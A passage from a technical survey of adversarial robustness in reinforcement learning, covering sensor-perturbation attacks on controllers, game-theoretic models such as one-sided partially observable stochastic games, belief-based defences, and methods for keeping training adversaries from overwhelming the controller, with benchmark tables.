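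Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably, but their tests of saved controllers leave some doubt. They attacked controllers from five points in training with the simpler method. On Walker2d, the return under attack went from 882 to 1,744, fell to 739, and then rose to 2,550 and 3,239. On Hopper, it reached 3,181 after 80% of training and ended at 2,244. Returns generally rose, but a designer who kept the last Hopper controller would have discarded a better one. The drops could have come from circling or from chance, since they tested only one training run per task and returns varied widely between episodes.

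ATLA alone had the most trouble with Ant. Zhang and colleagues also combined it with a penalty on changes in the controller's action when the reading moves within B(s), to reduce the network's oversensitivity. With an LSTM, adding the penalty to ATLA raised the worst-case return from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. Training with the penalty but no adversary had already achieved 2,511 and 3,028, better than ATLA alone on both tasks.

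### When a reading has thousands of numbers

Ant also exposes a problem in training a sensor adversary, which has to choose a complete reading at every step. On Ant that means 111 numbers, whereas RARL's adversary chooses a force of two numbers on Hopper. In Atari games, where the reading is an image, it means more than 6,000, a figure Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) cite in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* when they criticise learned adversaries as inefficient.

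An adversary that learns by trial and error has to discover which of the many possible changes to an image matter. Sun and colleagues found that ATLA's type of adversary did not become strong on Atari games in the training time they allowed. A weak adversary also weakens the defence, because a controller learns little from an opponent that rarely hurts it.

Sun and colleagues give the adversary fewer options. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and many different images lead the controller to the same action. In their method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), the adversary learns only which way to push the controller's decision. A separate calculation then finds a reading within B(s) that pushes the decision that way.

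The calculation uses the controller's network, which the designer has during training. Sun and colleagues prove that the best policy in this smaller problem still gives the strongest possible adversary. For randomised controllers, their program only approximates the calculation, so the guarantee no longer holds. The method also doesn't shrink the problem when the controller has more actions than the sensors have readings.

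They put this adversary into ATLA's alternating training and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared it with the strongest version of ATLA, which uses an LSTM and the penalty, under the same limits ε. The table gives the returns against newly trained adversaries of both types.

| Task | ATLA, against ATLA's adversary | ATLA, against PA-AD | PA-ATLA, against ATLA's adversary | PA-ATLA, against PA-AD |
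|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1232 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 3663 | 1224 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5058 | 2576 | 4872 | 3840 |
| Ant | 3765 | 220 | 3694 | 2986 |

The ATLA controller for Ant lost about 30% of its nominal return to the type of adversary it had trained with, but 96% to PA-AD. None of the hundreds of adversaries in the original evaluation had exposed this weakness. PA-ATLA's returns were 2% to 14% lower than ATLA's against the older type of adversary, but its gains against PA-AD were far larger. If we compare the lower of each controller's two returns, PA-ATLA does better on every task. But each method does better than the other against the type of adversary it trained with, and PA-ATLA's returns could fall in the same way if someone finds a stronger attack.

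The smaller problem also saves training time. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2 million training steps (5 million for Ant), at most half the original number. Against PA-AD, the PA-ATLA controllers scored about twice as high as the ATLA controllers on the first three tasks. On Ant, they scored 2,403, while the ATLA controllers scored −18.

Sun and colleagues report defence results for image inputs on one Atari game, BankHeist. An ordinary controller's score fell from 1,228 to 436 when the adversary could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, and to 284 when it could change each by three. The PA-ATLA controller scored 1,076 without an attack, 862 under the smaller attack and 757 under the larger. A controller trained with a smoothness penalty and without a co-trained adversary scored 836 and 644 under the same attacks, so PA-ATLA had a clear lead only under the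 larger one. Sun and colleagues did not test a controller trained with ATLA's original adversary on BankHeist, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from making the adversary's problem smaller.

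## What follows when only the adversary sees the true state

The adversaries in these experiments had two advantages over the controller. They saw the true state at every step, and they trained against a frozen controller, so they could learn its policy. A controller can remove only the second advantage, by making knowledge of its policy useless to the adversary.

### Seeing the state and knowing the policy

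The equilibrium controller in the report game earns 1/2 against every adversary, so revealing its policy would not reduce what it earns, provided that each random choice stays secret until the controller acts. Any other controller earns less than 1/2 once the adversary knows its policy.

An adversary that sees the true state can falsify the reports where an error does the most harm. Suppose that state 2 means an obstacle is ahead and occurs a fifth of the time. The penalty is 10 for missing an obstacle and 1 for braking unnecessarily. The controller follows every report, and the adversary may falsify a fifth of them. If the adversary picks reports at random, the average penalty is 0.2 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.56 per step. If it sees the state, it falsifies exactly the reports made when an obstacle is ahead, and the average penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 per step.

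In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) and *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) both treat sensor attacks as Stackelberg games in which the controller commits first. In the report game, the order of commitment makes no difference if both players can randomise. Over many steps, however, it can matter if the players have no memory.

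### Weighing a report against a belief

So far, the two states of the report game have been equally likely, and the adversary could falsify every report. Suppose instead that state 1 has probability 0.8, and that each attempt to falsify a report succeeds with probability e. The controller can ignore the reports and always choose action 1, which earns 0.8. Or it can follow every report, which earns at least 1 − e. It can therefore guarantee

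max(0.8, 1 − e).

The adversary can hold the controller to this amount. Suppose the adversary tries to falsify every report and e = 0.1. The controller then sees report "2" in state 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and in state 2 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. State 2 is still more likely, so the controller should follow the report, which earns it 0.9. At e = 0.2 both probabilities are 0.16, and the report no longer helps. If e is above 0.2, the adversary should still falsify only a fifth of the reports, because a sensor that is wrong too often becomes informative again.

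A controller's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible true state, given everything it has observed and done. In an ordinary POMDP, the controller updates its belief with Bayes' rule, which requires the sensor's error rates. Sun and Zheng point out that under attack these rates depend on the adversary's policy, which changes during training and is unknown once the controller is deployed. In the example, when the sensor reports "2", the true state is 2 with probability 69% if the adversary falsifies a tenth of the reports, but only 37% if it falsifies three tenths. The controller therefore can't calculate its belief without assuming something about the adversary, whereas the guarantee of max(0.8, 1 − e) assumes only the limit e.

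In this example, one of two deterministic policies is always good enough. With three states, the controller may have to randomise. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the perturbation sets B(1) = {1, 2}, B(2) = {2, 3} and B(3) = {3, 1}. Suppose the three states are equally likely and the controller earns 1 for naming the true one. A deterministic controller has to answer 1 to reports "1" and "2" to be sure of naming state 1, and 2 to reports "2" and "3" to be sure of naming state 2. It can't give both answers to report "2", and the other pairs of states conflict in the same way, so it can guarantee only 1/3. Each report could come from two states, so a controller that names one of the two at random is right half the time, whatever the adversary does.

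### What memory adds

Memory helps by giving the controller a more accurate prior over the current state. Suppose the state of the two-state game now changes from 1 to 2 with probability 0.05 per step and from 2 to 1 with probability 0.2, so that in the long run the system spends 80% of its time in state 1. With e = 0.3, a memoryless controller can guarantee an average of 0.8 per step by always choosing action 1.

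If the controller sees its reward after each step and remembers it, it knows which state the system was just in. After state 1, the prior for state 1 is 0.95, so the controller can guarantee 0.95. After state 2, the prior for state 2 is 0.8, so it can guarantee 0.8. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.92. The controller now depends less on the reports, though they are no more reliable than before.

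If the controller can't see its reward during use, it has only its own actions and the adversary's reports to work from. Sun and Zheng let it keep a list of the states that are still possible. After each action, the controller replaces the list with all states the system could have reached from those on it. When the next report arrives, it removes every state in which the adversary could not have sent that report.

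For example, suppose the adversary can shift the position reading of a car on a straight road by up to 2 metres. The first reading is 5, so the car is between 3 and 7. It drives 1 metre forward, which puts it between 4 and 8. The next reading is 9. That reading alone would allow any position from 7 to 11, but combined with the first it leaves only 7 to 8. The controller needs to know how the car moves and how large the shifts can be, but it doesn't need to know how the adversary chooses them.

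### Lies that give the adversary away

The adversary in this example let the controller narrow down the true position by shifting one reading down and the next one up. If it had reported 6 instead of 9, every position from 4 to 8 would have remained possible. Against a controller with memory, the adversary therefore has to account for what each false reading reveals.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts. In their basic model, a state is drawn at random at the start, and only one player learns it. The two players then repeatedly play the same zero-sum game in that state, and each sees the other's moves. The informed player gradually loses its advantage because its moves reveal what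 it knows.

In a simple example, the state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the adversary knows which. In every round, the adversary plays top or bottom and the controller plays left or right. The adversary scores 1 for top and left in state 1 or for bottom and right in state 2, and 0 otherwise. If it always plays top in state 1 and bottom in state 2, it scores 1/2 on average in the first round. But its first move reveals the state, so the controller can play right in state 1 or left in state 2 from then on, and the adversary never scores again. If the adversary plays top or bottom with equal probability regardless of the state, it reveals nothing and scores 1/4 on average in every round.

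Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the best long-run average for any such game. Let u(p) be the value of a single round when the informed player may not use its information and the uninformed player believes state 1 has probability p. The value of the repeated game is then Cav(u)(p). *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) defines Cav(u) as the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. In the example, u(p) = p(1−p) is already concave, so the adversary can't do better than to hide its information completely. In games where u has a dip, the informed player can gain by revealing some of its information. If u is low at p = 1/2 but high at 1/4 and 3/4, for example, it can make an opening move that depends partly on the state, so that the opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability.

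The theorem concerns long-run averages. In an episode with a known end, the adversary can hide its information until the last round, then use it to score 1/2 in that round because the controller has no time left to react. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies other ways of scoring an endless game, but the state still never changes. Renault allowed the state to change between rounds according to fixed probabilities and found a very similar formula, as *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) reports.

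In a sensor attack, the adversary chooses the reports the controller receives, and the controller's actions also change the state, so these games need a more general model.

### One-sided games

Horák, Bošanský and colleagues provide such a model in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2023). In a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, or one-sided POSG, chance draws the first state from a known distribution. Each step then goes as follows:

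1. The informed player sees the state. The uninformed player doesn't.
2. Both choose an action at the same time.
3. The system moves to a new state and produces an observation, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions.
4. The informed player sees everything that happened. The uninformed player sees only its own action and the observation, and not its reward.

What the controller can guarantee depends on its starting belief. In the report game, let b be the probability of state 1. Always choosing action 1 earns b, always choosing action 2 earns 1 − b, and following the reports earns at least 1 − e. The value of the game is therefore

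V(b) = max(b, 1 − b, 1 − e).

Each plan's guaranteed return is a straight line in the belief, and the value at each belief is given by the highest line. The same holds in general because the adversary sees the state and can choose its best reply separately for each starting state, so the guaranteed return of any fixed plan is an average over starting states, weighted by the belief. The maximum of straight lines is convex, so sharper beliefs are on average worth at least as much to the controller as vague ones.

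Horák and colleagues' solver builds on this. It keeps an upper bound on the value and a lower bound made of plans whose guarantees it has already calculated. It repeatedly explores situations where the two bounds are far apart, and stops when they differ by less than a chosen ε at the starting belief. Kaplowitz and colleagues show how the controller can use the result without knowing the adversary's policy. The controller starts with the plan that has the best guarantee at the starting belief and, after each action and report, switches to the continuation stored with that plan, so it never has to calculate its current belief.

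Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, analyse such games by dividing the players' information into common and private parts. In a sensor attack, the reports are common information, and the true state is private to the adversary. Kartik and Nayyar give each player a coordinator who knows only the common information and hands the player a rule for using its private information, such as "falsify a fifth of the reports in either state". Both coordinators know the same things, so their game can be solved backwards from the last step.

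For a fixed number of steps, Kartik and Nayyar prove that the game has a value whenever one player knows everything the other knows. The informed player is the defender in their application, but the mathematics is the same with the roles reversed. They also prove that the informed player can act optimally using only its private information and the belief implied by the common information. A sensor adversary therefore doesn't need a full record of the episode if it tracks the controller's beliefs.

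### No policy is best from every start

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this fails for memoryless controllers under sensor attack, but left open whether memory would help. Kaplowitz and colleagues use the same three-state environment to prove that it doesn't.

In that environment, a controller that always plays a₁ earns 1 per step from states 2 and 3, whatever the adversary reports, but nothing from state 1. With γ = 0.99, its discounted returns are 100 and 0. A controller that chooses between a₁ and a₂ at random earns a return of 50 from every state. A policy that was best from every starting state would have to guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1.

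To earn anything from state 1 when reports are honest, the controller must try a₂ after some number of consecutive "1" reports. But when the system starts in state 3, the adversary can send the same reports. The controller then tries a₂ in state 3, which earns 0 and moves the system out of the good state, so the return from state 3 falls below 100. Memory can't help because the controller remembers the same things in both cases.

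For a given starting distribution, an equilibrium exists if both players can remember everything and the game has finitely many states and actions. Kaplowitz and colleagues first prove this for games with a fixed number of steps, where von Neumann's theorem applies because each player has finitely many complete plans. They extend the result to endless games by letting the number of steps grow, which works because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. They also prove that the controller's equilibrium policies are exactly those with the best worst-case return.

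A designer therefore has to specify the distribution of starting states or, if they can't, could let an opponent choose it. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study problems in which an opponent picks the starting belief and then makes no further moves, and prove that an important class of these is a special case of the one-sided POSG. One could add the same opening move to a sensor attack. The controller would then get the best guarantee for the worst start, but not the best guarantee for each start.

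To compute equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert an SA-MDP into a one-sided POSG. The controller in an SA-MDP sees the report before it acts, whereas the players of a one-sided POSG act at the same time, so the conversion splits each step in two. In the first half, the adversary chooses the report while the controller makes a dummy move. In the second half, the controller acts while the adversary makes a dummy move. To keep the returns the same, each half-step uses a discount factor of √γ, and the rewards are divided by √γ. The two games are then equivalent, so any equilibrium of one translates directly into an equilibrium of the other.

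### Memory on both sides

When both players gain a memory, the controller can do worse. Kaplowitz and colleagues show this with a two-step game. The controller first chooses A or B. A leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and B leads to state 1 or 2. The adversary then sends a report from the perturbation sets given above, and the controller makes its final choice between A, B and C. In state 2, the reward is 2 for B and −1 for any other choice. In states 1 and 3, the reward is −2 for B and 0 for the right choice (A in state 1, C in state 3).

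A controller that always ends with B, whatever the report, earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, which averages 0. An adversary that remembers the first action can prevent any controller from averaging more than 0 by always reporting "3" after A and "2" after B, so that the reports carry no information. The value when both sides have memory is therefore 0.

Kaplowitz and colleagues give a value of 0.25 for two memoryless players, but this is a min-max value, in which the adversary commits first. If a memoryless controller commits first, the resulting max-min value is 0, so the game between memoryless players has no single value. Let b₂ and b₃ be the probabilities that the controller ends with B after report "2" and report "3". In state 2, the adversary sends whichever report makes B less likely, so the controller earns at most 3b₃ − 1. In state 3, the adversary can send "3", and the controller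 then earns at most −2b₃. After a first action of A, the average is therefore at most (b₃ − 1)/2, which is never above 0. The same argument with b₂ covers a first action of B.

The gap arises because a memoryless controller can't coordinate its random choices. Suppose the controller flips a coin at the start and follows one of these plans:

| First action | After report "1" | After report "2" | After report "3" |
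|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | C |
| B | A | A | B |

If q is the probability that a memoryless adversary reports state 2 truthfully, the first plan earns 1.5q − 0.5 and the second earns 1 − 1.5q. Choosing between them with equal probability earns 0.25 on average for every q, but the controller has to remember which plan it is following. By Kuhn's theorem, choosing a whole plan at random is equivalent to randomising at each step for a player with perfect memory. Without memory, this equivalence fails, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply to policies that randomise afresh at each step.

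From these payoffs one can work out what the controller can guarantee in each case:

| | Memoryless adversary | Adversary with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless controller | 0 | 0 |
| Controller with memory | 0.25 | 0 |

In this game, memory raises the controller's guarantee by 0.25, but giving the adversary memory too removes that gain. In any game, giving memory only to the controller can't lower its guarantee, and giving memory only to the adversary can't raise it. When both gain memory, the controller's guarantee can rise or fall.

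A controller with memory may look safer than it is if the test adversary has no memory. The coin-flipping controller, for example, earns 0.25 against every memoryless adversary, but an adversary that remembers the first action can hold it to −0.5 by misreporting state 2 after A and reporting it correctly after B. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their test adversaries an LSTM too.

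A policy can also look good simply because its opponent is playing an equilibrium strategy. In the memoryless equilibrium that Kaplowitz and colleagues list, the controller starts with A and then treats every report as true. It earns 0.25 against that equilibrium's adversary but would earn −1.5 against one that always lied.

### Freeway and the cost of an exact solution

Kaplowitz and colleagues also tested their solver on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They considered 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's normal start, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal, so the controller didn't need to look at the screen and the adversary had no effect. The researchers therefore searched for two starting positions whose images were similar enough to confuse. The controller was equally likely to start in either position, and the adversary could change the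 image by about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if it spread the change evenly.

The controller's return was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both players had a memory, and about 0.759 when neither had. Giving both players a memory recovered about 59% of what the memoryless controller lost to the adversary. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the controller detecting manipulation. The memoryless figure is approximate. It may also differ from the return a memoryless controller can guarantee, because a game between memoryless players may have no single value. The experiment changes both players' memory at once, so it doesn't show how much the controller gains from its own memory.

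Freeway took only 2.07 seconds to solve because many of its situations are equivalent and the program could merge them. Randomly generated games with four actions per step took much longer:

| Steps | States | Solving time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 |

The first three times in the table are averages over five games. Kaplowitz and colleagues estimate that every two extra steps multiply the time by 20 to 30, although the last two increases in the table are closer to 35 and 42. Even at a factor of 20, solving a 20-step game would take more than 200 years, and an episode of Gupta and Yang's pendulum lasts up to 1,000 steps. The solver needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory for the ten-step game. For larger games, Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest looking only a limited number of steps ahead or learning the value function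 through self-play, which would sacrifice the guarantee.

### Attacks are easier to compute than defences

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty entirely. McMahan and colleagues compare the adversary's problem with the controller's for attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, in any combination. Against a fixed memoryless controller, the adversary faces an MDP at most polynomially larger than the original problem, so it can compute the strongest attack efficiently. This extends Zhang and colleagues' result for sensor attacks alone.

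When the adversary can attack observations, the controller's problem is NP-hard even to solve approximately, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. The difficulty comes from the false observations. McMahan and colleagues show that the controller can efficiently compute an optimal memoryless defence in many cases when the adversary can attack only states, actions and rewards.

Defending against sensor attacks is hard partly because these attacks include ordinary bad sensors as a special case. If the adversary may send only one reading in each state, and several states share that reading, the adversary has no choices and the controller faces a POMDP, which is already hard to solve in general.

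NP-hardness describes the worst case over all problems, and a particular problem may be easy, as Freeway was. But the asymmetry means that testing a controller is in general easier than finding a good one.

### Approximate beliefs

Several methods give up exact equilibria and provide the controller with only approximate information about the true state. Sun and Zheng combine their list of possible states with *pessimistic Q-learning*. During training, a simulator supplies the true states, and the controller learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in true state s. Given a reading, the controller considers every state that could have produced it and chooses the action whose lowest estimate across those states is highest. The simulated adversary responds with the reading that leads the controller to the most harmful action.

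This rule can be too cautious because it ignores how likely each state is. In the report game with unlimited falsification, each action earns 0 in its worst case, so the rule can't choose between them. A controller that used the prior of 0.8 would choose action 1. The rule also never randomises, which limits its guarantee in the three-state game to 1/3 instead of 1/2. Shortening the list of possible states reduces the excess caution.

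In a continuous system, the exact list requires too much computation, so Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network that keeps several guesses about the true state and updates them after each step. They train it beforehand on episodes with a random controller and a random adversary. A strategic adversary will produce different sequences of readings, and Sun and Zheng leave open how well it could exploit or manipulate the controller's belief.

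For Atari games, Sun and Zheng add a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that has learned what valid screens look like. Most small changes to the pixels produce an image the game could never display, and the model replaces it with a plausible one. They report that their methods did much better than earlier ones under strong attacks and took far less computation than alternating training.

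Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, use probabilities instead of a worst case. Their *adversarial counterfactual error* is the expected return if the current reading were true and nobody interfered, minus the expected return under attack, given the controller's belief. For training they use a simpler quantity, the sum of the differences in reward over time. In the report game with e = 0.1, a controller that sees "2" and chooses action 2 would earn 1 if the report were true, but its expected reward is 0.69, so the error is 0.31. The algorithm is PPO with a penalty on this error, whose weight sets the balance between nominal and worst-case performance.

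The belief comes from a guess that the adversary wants to disrupt the controller's action as much as it can. For each state near the reading, A3B, the stronger version of the method, compares how much the reading would change the controller's action with how much the most disruptive reading available in that state would change it. The state's score is near 1 if the two changes are similar, because the adversary would then have had good reason to send this reading, and near 0 if a much more disruptive reading was available. Each state's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so two states with scores of 0.95 and 0.1 get probabilities of 70% and 30%. An adversary that sends less disruptive readings now to do more damage later would mislead this calculation.

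Belaire and colleagues tested the finished controllers against PA-AD, the adversary of Sun and colleagues that chooses a direction in which to push the controller's decision. They compared A3B with ordinary PPO, with WocaR, which trains on an estimate of the worst-case return, and with Protected, which prepares several policies and learns which to use over hundreds of complete runs against the adversary. They also tested Protected without this adaptation. The average returns were these:

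| Task | PPO | WocaR | A3B | Protected, no adaptation | Protected, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −388 | 4148 | 4478 | 2331 | 4411 |
| Walker2d | 427 | 3895 | 4931 | 4480 | 5803 |
| Hopper | 167 | 2387 | 2580 | 2210 | 2896 |
| Ant | −121 | 2779 | 3205 | 3103 | 4312 |

A3B had the highest return on every task among the methods that don't adapt during use. Its nominal return was at most 9% below PPO's, and on Walker2d it was higher. Protected, when allowed to adapt, did better than A3B on three of the four tasks, but Belaire and colleagues object that it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to learn from a series of crashes.

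The attackers trained for only 500 episodes against each controller, a lighter test than the hundreds of adversaries that Zhang and colleagues trained, so stronger attacks may well exist. The version of A3B in the table forms its belief from the current reading alone, so its results support weighing the possible true states against each other but provide little evidence about the value of memory. Belaire and colleagues describe their results with a history of readings as preliminary, and note that forming a belief from the longer history requires more computation.

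## Keeping the adversary from overwhelming the controller

A controller learns by comparing the returns of different actions. If the adversary wins during training whatever the controller does, those returns are all the same, and the controller can't learn to use its memory or beliefs. In the report game, for example, every policy earns 1/2 against an adversary that tells the truth half the time, so a controller that trusts every report gets no signal to change.

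### Uninformative failures

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated highway. The controller drives a car on a ramp and has to join the main lane before the ramp ends, while the adversary sets how aggressively another car accelerates. A zero-sum adversary soon learned to block the lane, and the controller learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. After about 20 training iterations, the controller's return fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, even in tests without an adversary.

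Walking robots have a similar problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots a simulated walker's state at 50,000 random steps of adversarial training. In many of these states, the walker's torso was low or tilted and it had almost no forward speed. A fallen walker gets little reward whatever it does next, so these steps contribute almost nothing to learning how to run.

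*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports three kinds of failure in training a simulated car against a zero-sum adversary. The car became too cautious to drive well, it failed early in training and never recovered, or it overfitted to an adversary that always pushed as hard as it could.

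A sensor adversary can make a task unsolvable without overpowering the controller's motors, by making different states look alike. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. False readings do little harm on open ground, where the same action works from many positions. But if the adversary completely hides the robot's position on the bridge, the robot cannot learn to cross it, however long it trains.

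Suppose the bridge is 1 metre wide. If the adversary can shift the reading by 0.2 metres, a robot that reads "centre" is at least 0.3 metres from either edge. If the adversary can shift the reading by 0.5 metres, the robot could be at either edge, and the two edges require opposite corrections. Earlier readings may help the robot tell the edges apart, but only if they narrowed down its position enough.

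In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) studied what happens when a player has no choices left. A Q-learning program played both sides of a simplified poker game. Halfway through, Kujur removed one player's option to bet, so that it could only check and then fold. Its average loss rose from 0.04 to 0.93 per hand as the opponent learned to exploit it. Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, the loss was 0.23. When the player kept a single real decision, it lost less than 0.07 per hand while the opponent kept learning. The comparison with control is loose because a controller with useless readings still has several actions, but the result suggests that a few useful decisions can make a large difference.

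### A partly cooperative adversary

Ma and colleagues changed the adversary's reward from −r₁ to

r₂ = −r₁ + r_c,

where r₁ is the controller's reward and r_c is a bonus for restraint. The car had to reach or keep a lane on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could alter its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum, and it received a bonus of 3 per step for each of the two that it kept below this limit. Ma and colleagues expected it to choose weak disturbances early in training, when almost anything upsets the controller, and stronger ones as the controller improved.

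The controller earns at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 per step even against perfect driving. The controller loses 5 if it crashes, and the episode ends. The crash gives the adversary 8.5 more than a step of perfect driving would, but the adversary then forgoes at least 2.5 for every remaining step of an episode that can last 200. It therefore earns more by keeping the car on the road, except near the end of the episode.

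The bonus worked best when combined with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against its opponent's average past behaviour. The resulting controller never crashed against an adversary newly trained to attack it. When the researchers changed the car's steering response or axle distance, this controller was safer than one trained without an adversary, and its driving performance was only slightly worse. Most of the other adversarially trained controllers, including some trained with the bonus, were worse in both safety and driving performance than the one trained without an adversary.

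### Keeping the task solvable

Huang and colleagues instead reward the adversary for creating tasks that some controller could solve. Their adversary maximises

α × (−R) + (1 − α) × V*,

where R is the controller's return and V* is the highest return that any controller could achieve against this adversary. They estimate V* by training a third learner, the oracle, against the current adversary. With α = 1, the game is zero-sum. With α = 1/2, the adversary maximises half the controller's regret, which here means the gap between V* and R.

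For example, suppose the adversary can create three situations:

| Situation | R | V* | Adversary's score, α = 1 | Score, α = 1/2 | Score, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Hard | 3 | 8 | −3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum adversary chooses the impossible situation. With α = 1/2 it chooses the hard one, and with α = 0 it chooses the easy one. As the controller gets better at the hard situation, the controller's regret there shrinks, so the adversary has to find another weakness.

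Huang and colleagues also treat training as a Stackelberg game, because designers fix a controller before they deploy it. Each controller update accounts for how the adversary's best response would change. This uses second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the parameter count, so the method requires heavy computation for large networks.

On the highway, the controller trained with α = 1/2 learned to enter the middle lane and continue directly to the leftmost lane, out of the other car's way. It also coped much better with unfamiliar levels of aggressiveness. Another task was to land a spacecraft while the adversary delayed the controller's commands. There, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust controllers, but 0.6 made them too cautious and 0 made them fragile. An automatic method for adjusting α did about as well as the best fixed values.

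If the adversary corrupts the sensor readings, the oracle would have to receive the same false readings as the controller. An oracle that saw the true state could do well even if the readings were useless, so V* would stay high and the adversary would have no incentive to keep the task solvable.

### Raising the difficulty gradually

Other methods leave the adversary's reward unchanged and limit its power early in training. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (CAT), which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, increases the adversary's strength linearly. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the increase starts after 20% of training and ends after 80%, regardless of how well the controller is performing.

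QARL, the bounded-rationality method of Reddi and colleagues, instead lowers the adversary's entropy bonus as the controller improves. The adversary can use its full force from the start. It chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp(−J(s, a)/τ),

where J(s, a) is the return that the action leaves the controller and the temperature τ is the weight of the bonus. If two pushes would leave returns of 8 and 10, the adversary chooses the more harmful one 55% of the time at τ = 10, 88% at τ = 1, and almost always at τ = 0.1.

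The algorithm draws τ from a distribution and moves it towards zero in small steps, as long as the controller's expected return stays above a floor. This floor prevents only complete failure. In Wu and colleagues' experiments it was 10 for a running walker, whereas the final QARL controllers had returns of about 250.

Reddi and colleagues also tried the same automatic schedule on the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature. On 15 tasks, they compared the methods with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary. In the table, performance is the return against a new adversary trained against the frozen controller, and robustness is the return under changed physics, such as a different mass or friction.

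| Method | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic force schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Both methods that gradually increased the force did worse under attack than RARL, which allows full force throughout, so a gradual start alone doesn't explain QARL's advantage. QARL may do better because a random adversary sometimes pushes hard, which exposes the controller to strong disturbances early without making it face them all the time.

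*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) continually adjusts the attack's strength. It uses Tessler and colleagues' blended action, (1−ε)a + εā, where a is the controller's action and ā the adversary's. In a preliminary test, a fixed weight of ε = 0.2 greatly reduced returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the training environment, while ε = 0.01 did not. But the stronger attack made most controllers more robust to changes in mass.

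Their method starts at ε = 0.1 and tracks the distance d between the two actions. It changes the weight according to

ε ← ε + c × sign(d̄ − d) × σ(|d̄ − d|),

where d̄ is a running average of past distances, c is a constant, and σ scales the size of the change. The weight thus rises when the adversary's action is closer to the controller's than usual, and falls when it is further away. On four walking and running tasks, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction, this method did better than ordinary SAC and a fixed weight.

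Another test on Hopper, this time with falsified readings, raises doubts about why the method works. Liu and colleagues varied β, the share of the old average that d̄ keeps at each step. With β = 0.5, the controller earned 2,621 under attack. With β = 1, d̄ stays at its initial value of zero, so by the formula ε can only fall. The controller still earned 2,566, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 800. Raising the attack's strength when the adversary seems weak therefore made little difference in this test.

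### Leaving part of the reward within reach

Schott and colleagues limit the adversary separately in each state. For a state s and action a, let Q_nom be the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst the best achievable return against the strongest attack in the perturbation set. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if, for every state and action, a controller adapted to the attack can still achieve at least

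Q_worst + α(Q_nom − Q_worst).

If the controller's best return is 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest attack, α = 0.6 requires the adversary to leave the controller able to achieve a return of at least 6.8. This limits the adversary to small perturbations on the narrow bridge but allows large ones on open ground.

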